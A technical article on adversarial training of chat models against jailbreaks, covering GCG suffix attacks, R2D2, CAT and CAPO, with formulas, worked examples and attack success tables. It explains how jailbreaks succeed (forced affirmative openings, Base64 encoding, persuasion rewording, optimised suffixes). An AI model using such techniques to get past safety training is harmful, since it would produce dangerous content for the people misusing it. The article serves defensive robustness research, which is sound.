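# Adversarial training of language models in embedding space and in token space

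## Adversarial training and the two places an attack can act

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust against inputs designed to make it fail. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a damaging input, and the training then adjusts the model to handle it correctly. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual aim is for the model to refuse harmful requests even when a user has disguised or manipulated them. The search can change the text of the request or the lists of numbers into which the model converts that text. Searching over the numbers takes far less computation, but it produces inputs that no user can type, so researchers need to measure how much training on them protects against inputs that users can type.

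The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes adversarial training as almost ubiquitous on state-of-the-art models, but adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the method "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. Results also differ widely between companies. In the tests behind FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some systems resisted every family of attack tried, while others had numerous weaknesses. All these results are for whole products, which often have filters around the trained model, so they do not show how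 much adversarial training contributes.

### From text to tokens to embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The model then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. Mistral 7B, a small open model used repeatedly in experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023).

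The input is discrete until the look-up, and everything after that is arithmetic on real numbers. Each layer transforms the vectors, and the final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The training formulas below use that logarithm.

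### Jailbreaks, and why safety training fails

After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimised to make the model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work.

The researchers called the first reason competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with words such as "Absolutely! Here's". The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful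 material. The second reason is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 that the researchers had drawn from the developers' own safety testing. The explanation has remained useful for building attacks, but it is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

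*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a more mechanical account. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models, which had no safety training, token by token on harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". So a model can look safe after learning little more than how to open a reply. Conversely, as the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes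 current models in these terms, but it relies on the same 2024 evidence.

This is why many attacks aim only at an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". If that becomes likely, the rest tends to follow. Attacks on text come in two broad types:

- A token-level attack optimises individual tokens, usually a suffix of apparent gibberish placed after the request. The standard one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.
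- A prompt-level attack rewords the whole request in natural language. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model revises the wording over repeated attempts; PAP applies a stock of persuasion strategies.

### The min-max objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

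Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct output, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such pairs. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the changes the attacker may make.

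In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ typically lets every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount, and the attacker usually searches it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in $\mathcal{S}$, computes how the loss responds to each input number, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left $\mathcal{S}$, and repeats. The trainer then takes an ordinary training step on the altered input.

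Nobody can prove that this search finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that any much more damaging changes are hard to find with gradients. Their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

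If the worst-case loss is small, no change inside $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model on the data in question. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so the choice of perturbation set is the main decision in adversarial training. The two approaches to language models differ in this choice.

### Why the attack on a language model is targeted

An attacker of an image classifier wins with any wrong label, so the inner search simply pushes the model away from the right one. That attack is untargeted. For a harmful request the right output is a refusal, and almost everything that is not a refusal is harmless, including gibberish and a change of subject. An attack that only made refusals unlikely could end up there. The language-model version therefore fixes one specific harmful answer, written $\hat{y}$, and searches for the change that makes this answer most likely:

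$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}(x)}\ \log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

where $f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability the model gives to $\hat{y}$ after the altered prompt. For a request for bomb-making instructions, $\hat{y}$ would be a text that begins by agreeing to supply them.

The correction after the attack has three parts, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench* as part of a training method called R2D2. In the notation of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, they are:

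$$L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_{\theta}(y\mid x+\delta^{*}),\qquad L_{\text{away}}=\log f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*}),\qquad L_{\text{utility}}=-\log f_{\theta}(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Training minimises the sum of the toward, away and utility losses. Under attack, the toward loss falls as a safe answer $y$, a refusal, becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The utility loss uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$ and no attack. Without it, the model could reduce the first two losses simply by refusing every request.

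The away loss exists in two forms. Mazeika and colleagues wrote it as $-\log(1-f_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*}))$, which flattens out near zero once the harmful answer is improbable. The logarithm in the form above has no lower bound, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making an already improbable answer less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the flattening form in their own method and could not find a setting that gave both robustness and a useful model. R2D2 was trained with the flattening form, so their result does not rule it out for other methods.

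### The two perturbation sets

If the attacker works on text, the natural perturbation set is the set of all suffixes of some fixed length. With Mistral 7B's vocabulary and a suffix of 20 tokens, the number of possibilities is

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{90}.$$

No computer can try every possible token sequence. Tokens are also discrete, so an attacker cannot change "study" by a small amount and watch the probability of $\hat{y}$ rise a little. Gradients can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to test candidates by running the model on them.

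If the attacker works on embeddings, the prompt keeps its tokens and each token's vector moves a little. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$, the altered input is $E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n$, and the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{emb}}=\{\delta : \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The radius $\epsilon$ is the largest distance any one embedding may move. In a 30-token prompt to Mistral 7B, the attacker can adjust 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 real numbers. This is much easier than choosing 20 tokens, because the model's output varies smoothly with every one of these numbers. A single backward pass (the same computation that ordinary training uses) gives the direction in which to move them all at once. PGD then works much as it does for images.

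The drawback is that most perturbed embeddings match no token. The embedding table holds only 32,000 vectors, isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a small shift from one vector will almost never land on another. Dékány and colleagues (2025), whose paper *MIXAT* combines the two kinds of attack, give this mismatch as a reason models trained only on perturbed embeddings often stay vulnerable to text attacks.

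If the text has a fixed length and perturbations can be any size, an embedding attacker can do everything a text attacker can and more, since swapping one word for another is just a large move in embedding space. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes its embedding-based adversary as "strictly stronger" than a text-based one for roughly this reason. This can fail when perturbations are limited to a small ball around each token's vector, because the vectors of all other tokens may lie outside it. A suffix also adds positions to the prompt, which cannot be done by moving existing vectors. Robustness inside the ball therefore does not imply robustness to suffixes or rewordings, and any protection against those has to come from generalisation.

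### Work before 2024

Perturbing embeddings predates chatbots and was first used to reduce overfitting, not to improve security. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) noted that a perturbed embedding maps to no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, and offered the method only as a way to reduce overfitting. A variant that needs no labels cut the error rate on a set of film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Three later systems applied the idea to BERT and related models, which classify text rather than write replies. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalised a model when small changes to its input embeddings changed its output a lot, so that it would not overfit small datasets. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, was also not aimed at security, and raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection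 of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) applied perturbations during pretraining as well. Its system, ALUM, improved accuracy on both ordinary benchmarks and benchmarks of deliberately misleading text. This was an early sign that training on embeddings that match no real text can help a model handle real text, though the task was to label text correctly and nobody was trying to extract a harmful answer.

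Early attempts to train chat models against text attacks failed. In mid-2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that the available text attacks failed even where a successful input was guaranteed to exist. GCG provided a much stronger attack within weeks, but *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimated that it needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Crafting one suffix could take hours on several processors. Jain and colleagues judged this infeasible inside a training loop, so they instead used prompts that people had written to provoke misbehaviour, mixing them into a fifth of the training steps with a refusal as the answer. This left GCG's success rate unchanged at 96%. Further training of a model that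 already followed instructions brought the rate to 95%. A variant that also pushed down the harmful answers, in effect an away loss, made the model respond to most requests by repeating single words such as "cannot", and reducing the harmful prompts to a twentieth of the steps did not fix this.

This failure is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks. The experiment had no inner maximisation, so the model was never trained on the kind of input that later broke it, as Jain and colleagues noted. The starting model also complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, so it had almost no refusal behaviour to make robust. In 2024 two groups restored the inner maximisation. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG suffixes in R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues used perturbed embeddings in CAT.

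## Training against attacks made of real text

In discrete adversarial training, each training step includes a search, called the inner attack, that produces text a user could type. The reference procedure is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues published in *HarmBench* alongside a large comparison of attacks and models. R2D2 uses GCG as its inner attack, and much of its design is meant to keep GCG's computation manageable.

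### One iteration of GCG

GCG starts from a harmful request, a target answer and a suffix of arbitrary tokens, usually 20. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. Each iteration replaces one token of the suffix:

1. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the embedding $e_i$ at each suffix position. If position $i$ holds token $v$, swapping in token $w$ should change the loss by about $\nabla_{e_i}L\cdot(E(w)-E(v))$.
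2. The algorithm shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix, and draws about 512 of them at random.
3. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The third step is needed because the estimate in the first is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The third step is also the slow one. A full attack repeats the cycle hundreds of times, and Mazeika and colleagues report that producing one suffix takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training run has 500 steps, with eight attacks in each. If every attack started from scratch, the attacks alone would take more than 1,300 hours on one A100.

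### The R2D2 training loop

R2D2 avoids most of this work by carrying suffixes over from one training step to the next, an idea borrowed from research on fast adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a harmful request with its current suffix and a target string. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each suffix with five GCG iterations against the current model, and keep the new version in the pool.
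3. Compute the toward and away losses on the eight improved prompts, with one fixed refusal as the safe answer and the target string as the harmful one.
4. Compute the utility loss on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a large collection of machine-written dialogues.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.

Every 50 steps the procedure resets a fifth of the pool, to keep the attacks varied.

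Carrying suffixes over is reasonable because one training step changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that came close to working is usually a good place to resume. But the attacks are still only partly optimized. A given test case comes up about once in 22 steps, so even one that was never reset would receive only about 110 GCG iterations over the whole run, while an attacker can easily run 500 against the finished model.

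Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, so they had to train the model to hold a conversation as well as to refuse. Even with the pool, the training took over 100 processor-hours.

### What R2D2 achieved

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Against GCG, R2D2's ASR was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Mazeika and colleagues also tried two variants of GCG, one that optimises a single suffix for many requests and another that reuses suffixes optimised on other models. Averaged over all three versions, R2D2's ASR was about a quarter of that of Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. Running GCG for more iterations did not help, because its loss stayed high. Part of R2D2's measured robustness may be specific to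 this test, since the away loss had trained the model against the kind of target string that GCG tries to elicit.

Across a wider set of attacks, R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR of the models compared, behind the two Llama 2 models. It resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model and much of the same code. The improvement was smaller for attacks that do not resemble GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and a method in which a language model writes new prompts imitating earlier ones. The researchers concluded that training might need several different attacks.

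The 2025 re-test in *MIXAT* shows that the protection is uneven. The table gives its attack success rates (ASR) in per cent. AutoDAN mutates and recombines jailbreaks written by people, and the worst-case ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B, no defence | Zephyr 7B with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 |
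| AutoDAN | 90.0 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| Worst case | 100.0 | 77.5 |

The samples behind these figures are small. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, followed the same test design and give its size as 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. A model with a true ASR of 5.9% would show no successes in 40 attempts about 9% of the time, so the zero for GCG does not contradict the original result. PAP succeeded on 26 of the 40 requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 78%, and even the low end is far above the GCG figure. The low rates for PAIR and TAP are harder to reconcile with the original account, which identified them as attacks against which R2D2 helped less. Both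 attacks depend on which language model rewords the requests and how many attempts it gets, which might explain the difference.

As the first row of the table shows, Zephyr 7B complied with 85% of harmful requests even without an attack, so much of the improvement in every row may come from learning to refuse harmful requests at all. R2D2 refuses even many harmless requests, yet persuasion attacks still succeeded against it more than half the time.

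An optimised suffix leaves the harmful request in plain view, with gibberish after it, so a model can do well in training by recognising the request and ignoring the rest. PAP rewrites the request itself, so what the model learned to recognise may no longer be there. This is a plausible explanation for why a model that resists optimised suffixes gives in to persuasion, but the re-test does not establish it. *HarmBench* says that adversarial training against small, meaning-preserving changes makes a model's behaviour smoother, whereas training against unrestricted text should restrict what the model can output at all. If R2D2 had restricted outputs in this general way, the wording of the request would matter much less than it does.

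The problem also arises without suffixes. When Dékány and colleagues trained the same model on PAP's rewordings, PAP almost stopped working, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests and the worst-case ASR was again 77.5%. Training on real text therefore does not by itself protect against real-text attacks in general. The perturbation set covers only the kind of text that the inner attack produces, so anyone who chooses a discrete method for its realistic training inputs still has to check which attacks those inputs resemble.

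### Computing the attacks in advance

The variant of R2D2 that needs the least compute removes the search from the training loop. The trainer generates a set of adversarial prompts once, pairs them with refusals and fine-tunes the model on this fixed set. The prompts can be generated in parallel on separate machines and reused for several models. But the attacks no longer adapt to the model, so once it has learned to refuse the prompts in the set, there is no further search for its remaining weaknesses.

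The failed experiment by Jain and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks written by people. Comparing it with R2D2 does not isolate the value of updating the attacks, because the two also differed in their starting model, losses and type of prompt. *HarmBench* mentions an intermediate design, from 2023 work by Ge and colleagues, that generated new test cases four times during training.

*Adversarial Tuning* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2024) reduced the computation needed to generate the prompts. The method first sorts the harmful requests into clusters by topic and learns one shared suffix per cluster from a small sample. The search proposes token swaps much as GCG does, but it accepts a batch of changes only if the new suffix succeeds on more of a separate set of requests, as scored by a judge model. The method then refines the shared suffix for each individual request. Because the shared suffix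 is close to a working attack, refinement took about 20 iterations on average, compared with 313 for ordinary GCG. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers, and the fine-tuning used only a toward loss.

A second stage adds reworded requests. One language model suggests a strategy, another writes a disguised version of the request, and a judge scores the first-stage model's reply. These steps repeat until they produce a strong prompt, and the best prompts become data for another round of fine-tuning. The attacks are fixed within each stage, but the second set targets weaknesses that remain after the first stage.

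On Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, the suffix stage alone reduced PAIR's ASR from 35% to 12% on requests held out from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The second stage brought it to zero. The average ASR over five attacks fell from 51% to zero. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned seven other models on the prompts generated with Llama-2-7B. AutoDAN's ASR fell on all seven, for example from 85% to 4% on Vicuna-13B and from 17% to 10% on Llama-2-13B, so prompts generated with one model can help protect another.

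These results are less general than they look, because the test of "unknown" jailbreaks used new harmful requests but the same five attacks, and the second training stage closely resembles two of them, PAIR and TAP. The figures for GCG are also hard to interpret, because they depend heavily on how success is measured. Against the undefended Vicuna-13B, GCG succeeded on 92% of requests when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 15% when a GPT-based judge scored the answers. After training, the two figures were 12% and zero. The method looks effective against rewordings similar to those used in training, but the results do not show how well it would work against PAP-style persuasion.

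### Training on short suffixes

Another way to save computation is to search for fewer tokens by training on shorter suffixes. Attackers can use suffixes of any length, and longer ones tend to be stronger, but Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that the training length needed to defend against them grows only with the square root of the attack length.

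Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model: a single layer of linear attention, a stripped-down transformer, that learns to do regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples $(x_i,y_i)$ in which $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ for some hidden vector $w$, followed by a new input whose answer the model must predict. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the model's error under attack is at most

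$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input.

The last term reflects attack damage, which grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$ and with the square of the coefficients through which the model uses the examples. Training against longer attacks shrinks those coefficients roughly in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, so squaring them gives the fourth power of $M_{\text{train}}$. Doubling the length of the training attacks is therefore enough to keep the term constant when the test attack is four times as long.

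The theorem describes how the lengths scale but gives no number of tokens for any real model. It assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and that training minimises a simplified upper bound on the loss. The first term of the bound, $O(d)$, is of the same order as the error of a model that ignores the examples and always predicts zero, so the bound cannot show that the defended model is still useful. The attack in the proof is also untargeted, unlike a jailbreak.

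The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. The search ran for 150 iterations with 64 candidates each. Each of the 125 training steps combined eight attacked prompts with 56 ordinary ones, and the objective had toward and utility losses but no away loss. The test used 100 harmful requests and suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. It was strict because an attack counted as successful if any of ten sampled replies was harmful.

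Training on 20-token suffixes reduced GCG's success by at least 30% at every attack length on all five models. The effect is clearest on the larger Vicuna-13B, for which the researchers report these GCG success rates in per cent:

| Attack suffix (tokens) | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 94 | 19 | 9 |
| 20 | 99 | 30 | 11 |
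| 40 | 96 | 53 | 6 |
| 60 | 98 | 55 | 6 |
| 80 | 96 | 67 | 6 |
| 100 | 99 | 70 | 8 |
| 120 | 98 | 68 | 7 |

Training on five tokens protects well against attacks of the same length but poorly against long ones. Training on 20 tokens protects against attacks up to six times the training length. Across the five smaller models, GCG's attack success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with coefficients above 0.7. This agrees with the theory but isn't specific evidence for the square root, since many other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length would also correlate with the results. The exact exponent matters little in practice. The 20 tokens that GCG normally uses appear to be enough, and training on 20 takes about a third less time than training on 50.

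The benefit extends to other suffix attacks, but it varies. Success rates for AmpleGCG and a second attack also called AutoDAN fell to nearly zero in most cases. Against BEAST and GCQ, the relation with suffix length appeared on only some models. Using BEAST instead of GCG as the inner attack also worked. In tests on two models, training this way on 30-token suffixes reduced success rates from nearly 100% to around 20%.

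Training on suffix attacks gave mixed protection against attacks without a suffix. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed role-play scenario, stopped working on the two models tested once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. PAIR still worked, but less often. On Vicuna-7B its ASR fell from 84% to 53% with five-token training suffixes and to 42% with 20 tokens, but was 55% with 50 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%, with no gain from longer suffixes. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks and other attacks may work through different mechanisms. If so, training on a second kind of attack would be a better use of computation than training on longer suffixes.

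## Training against perturbed embeddings, step by step

The methods described so far spend most of their computation searching for adversarial text. CAT (continuous adversarial training), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that search. It keeps R2D2's toward, away and utility losses, but its inner attack perturbs the embeddings of the prompt's own tokens instead of adding a suffix. Ten gradient steps produce an attack from scratch, so CAT needs no pool of partly optimised suffixes.

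### One training step of CAT

CAT takes its harmful requests $x$ and harmful answers $\hat{y}$ from HarmBench's adversarial training set, and the safe answer $y$ is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A training step runs as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the harmful request, and start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Run the model on the perturbed request followed by the harmful answer. This gives the log-probability of the answer, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to each embedding. The model's weights stay fixed.
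3. Move every embedding a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. If the total change to a token's embedding is now longer than the radius, shrink it to the length of the radius.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten gradient steps.
5. Keep the final perturbation fixed and compute the toward and away losses on the perturbed request. Compute the utility loss on ordinary conversations with no perturbation, then update the weights to reduce the weighted sum of the three.

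The model writes no text during the attack. Because the harmful answer is already part of the input, one forward pass gives the probability of all its tokens. For token $i$, the update in step 3 is

$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_i^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big),\qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|}\Big).$$

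Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks any change longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged.

The toward and away losses use the same perturbation, which is optimized to make the harmful answer likely. A different perturbation might make the refusal even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack for the toward loss, but left it for future work because it would need more computation.

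### The attack step by hand

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and one token's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The radius is 0.1, the step size is 0.08, and the gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability is (0.3, −0.4). Increasing the first number or decreasing the second therefore makes the harmful answer more likely.

The signs of the gradient are (1, −1), so the proposed change is (0.08, −0.08). Its length is $\sqrt{0.08^2+0.08^2}\approx 0.113$, which exceeds the radius of 0.1. Multiplying the change by 0.1/0.113 gives (0.071, −0.071), and the perturbed embedding is (0.671, 0.729).

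To a first approximation, this raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.3 × 0.071 + 0.4 × 0.071 ≈ 0.05, so the answer becomes about 5% more likely. The attack moves all the tokens at once, and if each of 30 tokens contributed this much, the answer would become more than four times as likely.

Now suppose that a neighbouring token has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). It lies $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.28$ away, well outside the ball. The attack happens to move straight towards it, but the ball's boundary stops it about a third of the way there. Further steps could only move the embedding within the ball, so the model trains on an input that lies between the two tokens' embeddings and corresponds to neither token.

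The sign function gives both numbers equal weight, although the second matters more. It suits image attacks in which each pixel has its own limit. When the limit applies to the total distance, as it does here, following the gradient itself is more efficient. The best change of length 0.1 would be (0.06, −0.08). The sign rule achieves 99% of the possible gain in this two-dimensional example, but it would achieve about 80% with thousands of dimensions and normally distributed gradient entries.

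In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) use the more efficient direction. They divide the gradient by its length, then multiply it by the step size. In this example, the first change is (0.048, −0.064), which has length 0.08 and so needs no shrinking.

### Keeping the losses in balance

CAT gives the toward and away losses a weight of 0.5 each and the utility loss a weight of 1. In preliminary experiments the away loss still tended to dominate, and the models that pushed it furthest stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off $c$ to each of these two losses, below which further improvement hardly counts:

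$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'>c,\\[2pt] 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'\le c,\end{cases}$$

where $L'$ is the original loss. Below the cut-off the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its former size. The cut-offs are 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If each loss is the log-probability of a whole answer, as in the formulas, training largely stops pushing once the refusal has a probability of about 61% and the harmful answer one of about 0.7%.

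The formula printed in the original paper swaps the two cases, and Fu and Wang repeat it. An implementation of CAT that followed the printed formula would almost switch off the toward loss while refusals were still improbable, which is when the model most needs correcting. The original paper's appendix describes clamping values below the threshold, which matches the version above and the stated aim of preventing over-optimisation.

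The cut-offs do not fully protect the model's usefulness, and the best values depend on the model. Fu and Wang measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to compare the tested model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length. For Vicuna-7B, it fell from 77% before training to 24% after CAT with the original cut-offs, and to 37% with looser ones (1.0 for the toward loss and −3 for the away loss). The looser cut-offs gave better win rates on four of the six models tested and made almost no difference on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was 46% with the looser cut-offs and 52% with the original ones.

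As another safeguard, CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, so a batch of 64 contains 56 UltraChat conversations and eight attacked requests.

CAT saves memory in two further ways. It freezes the model's original weights and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each linear layer of the transformer, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It also rounds the frozen weights to 4-bit values, which is called quantisation. Xhonneux and colleagues chose LoRA because they lacked the resources to train all the weights, so they did not test whether full training would work better.

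CAT starts from models that already follow instructions, whereas R2D2 started from a base model. Xhonneux and colleagues originally used Gemma (2 billion parameters), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, and added Llama 2 7B in the conference version. A run consists of 780 weight updates.

### CAPO: the same attack with a preference loss

Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), which uses the same attack but replaces all three losses with one. CAPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference, and rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant that sets a specific target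 for how much more strongly the model should favour that answer.

In CAPO the refusal $y$ is the preferred answer and the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ is the rejected one. With $\theta_0$ for the reference model's weights, the loss is

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

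averaged over the harmful examples. The published equation has a minus sign in front of the loss. That sign belongs with DPO's logarithm, and with IPO's square it would reward the model for moving away from the target.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose that on the clean prompt the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful answer −10, a gap of 8 in favour of refusing. At the start of training, the attack changes the current model's values to −9 and −3, a gap of −6, so $h=-6-8=-14$. With $\beta=0.25$, the main setting, the target is $1/(2\beta)=2$ and the loss is $(-14-2)^2=256$. The loss reaches zero when the gap under attack is 10, for example with log-probabilities of −1 and −11. The model then prefers refusal under attack slightly more than the reference model did on the clean prompt.

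CAPO can work without utility data because this target is finite. The away loss in CAT can always fall further, so CAT needs ordinary examples and cut-offs to limit it. In CAPO, overshooting the target raises the loss again. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on moving away from the original model's distribution. However, this protects ordinary conversations only indirectly, because none of them appear in training. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both could become less likely together.

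This indirect protection worked reasonably well in experiments on two small models. CAPO without utility data preserved usefulness about as well as CAT did with it, or better, though both methods reduced it. After CAPO, Phi-3-mini answered 90% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 65% after CAT and 97.5% before training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about two points with either method. Gemma still answered all 40 requests, but its score for conversation quality on MT-Bench fell from 5.76 out of 10 to 4.58 with CAPO and 4.64 with CAT.

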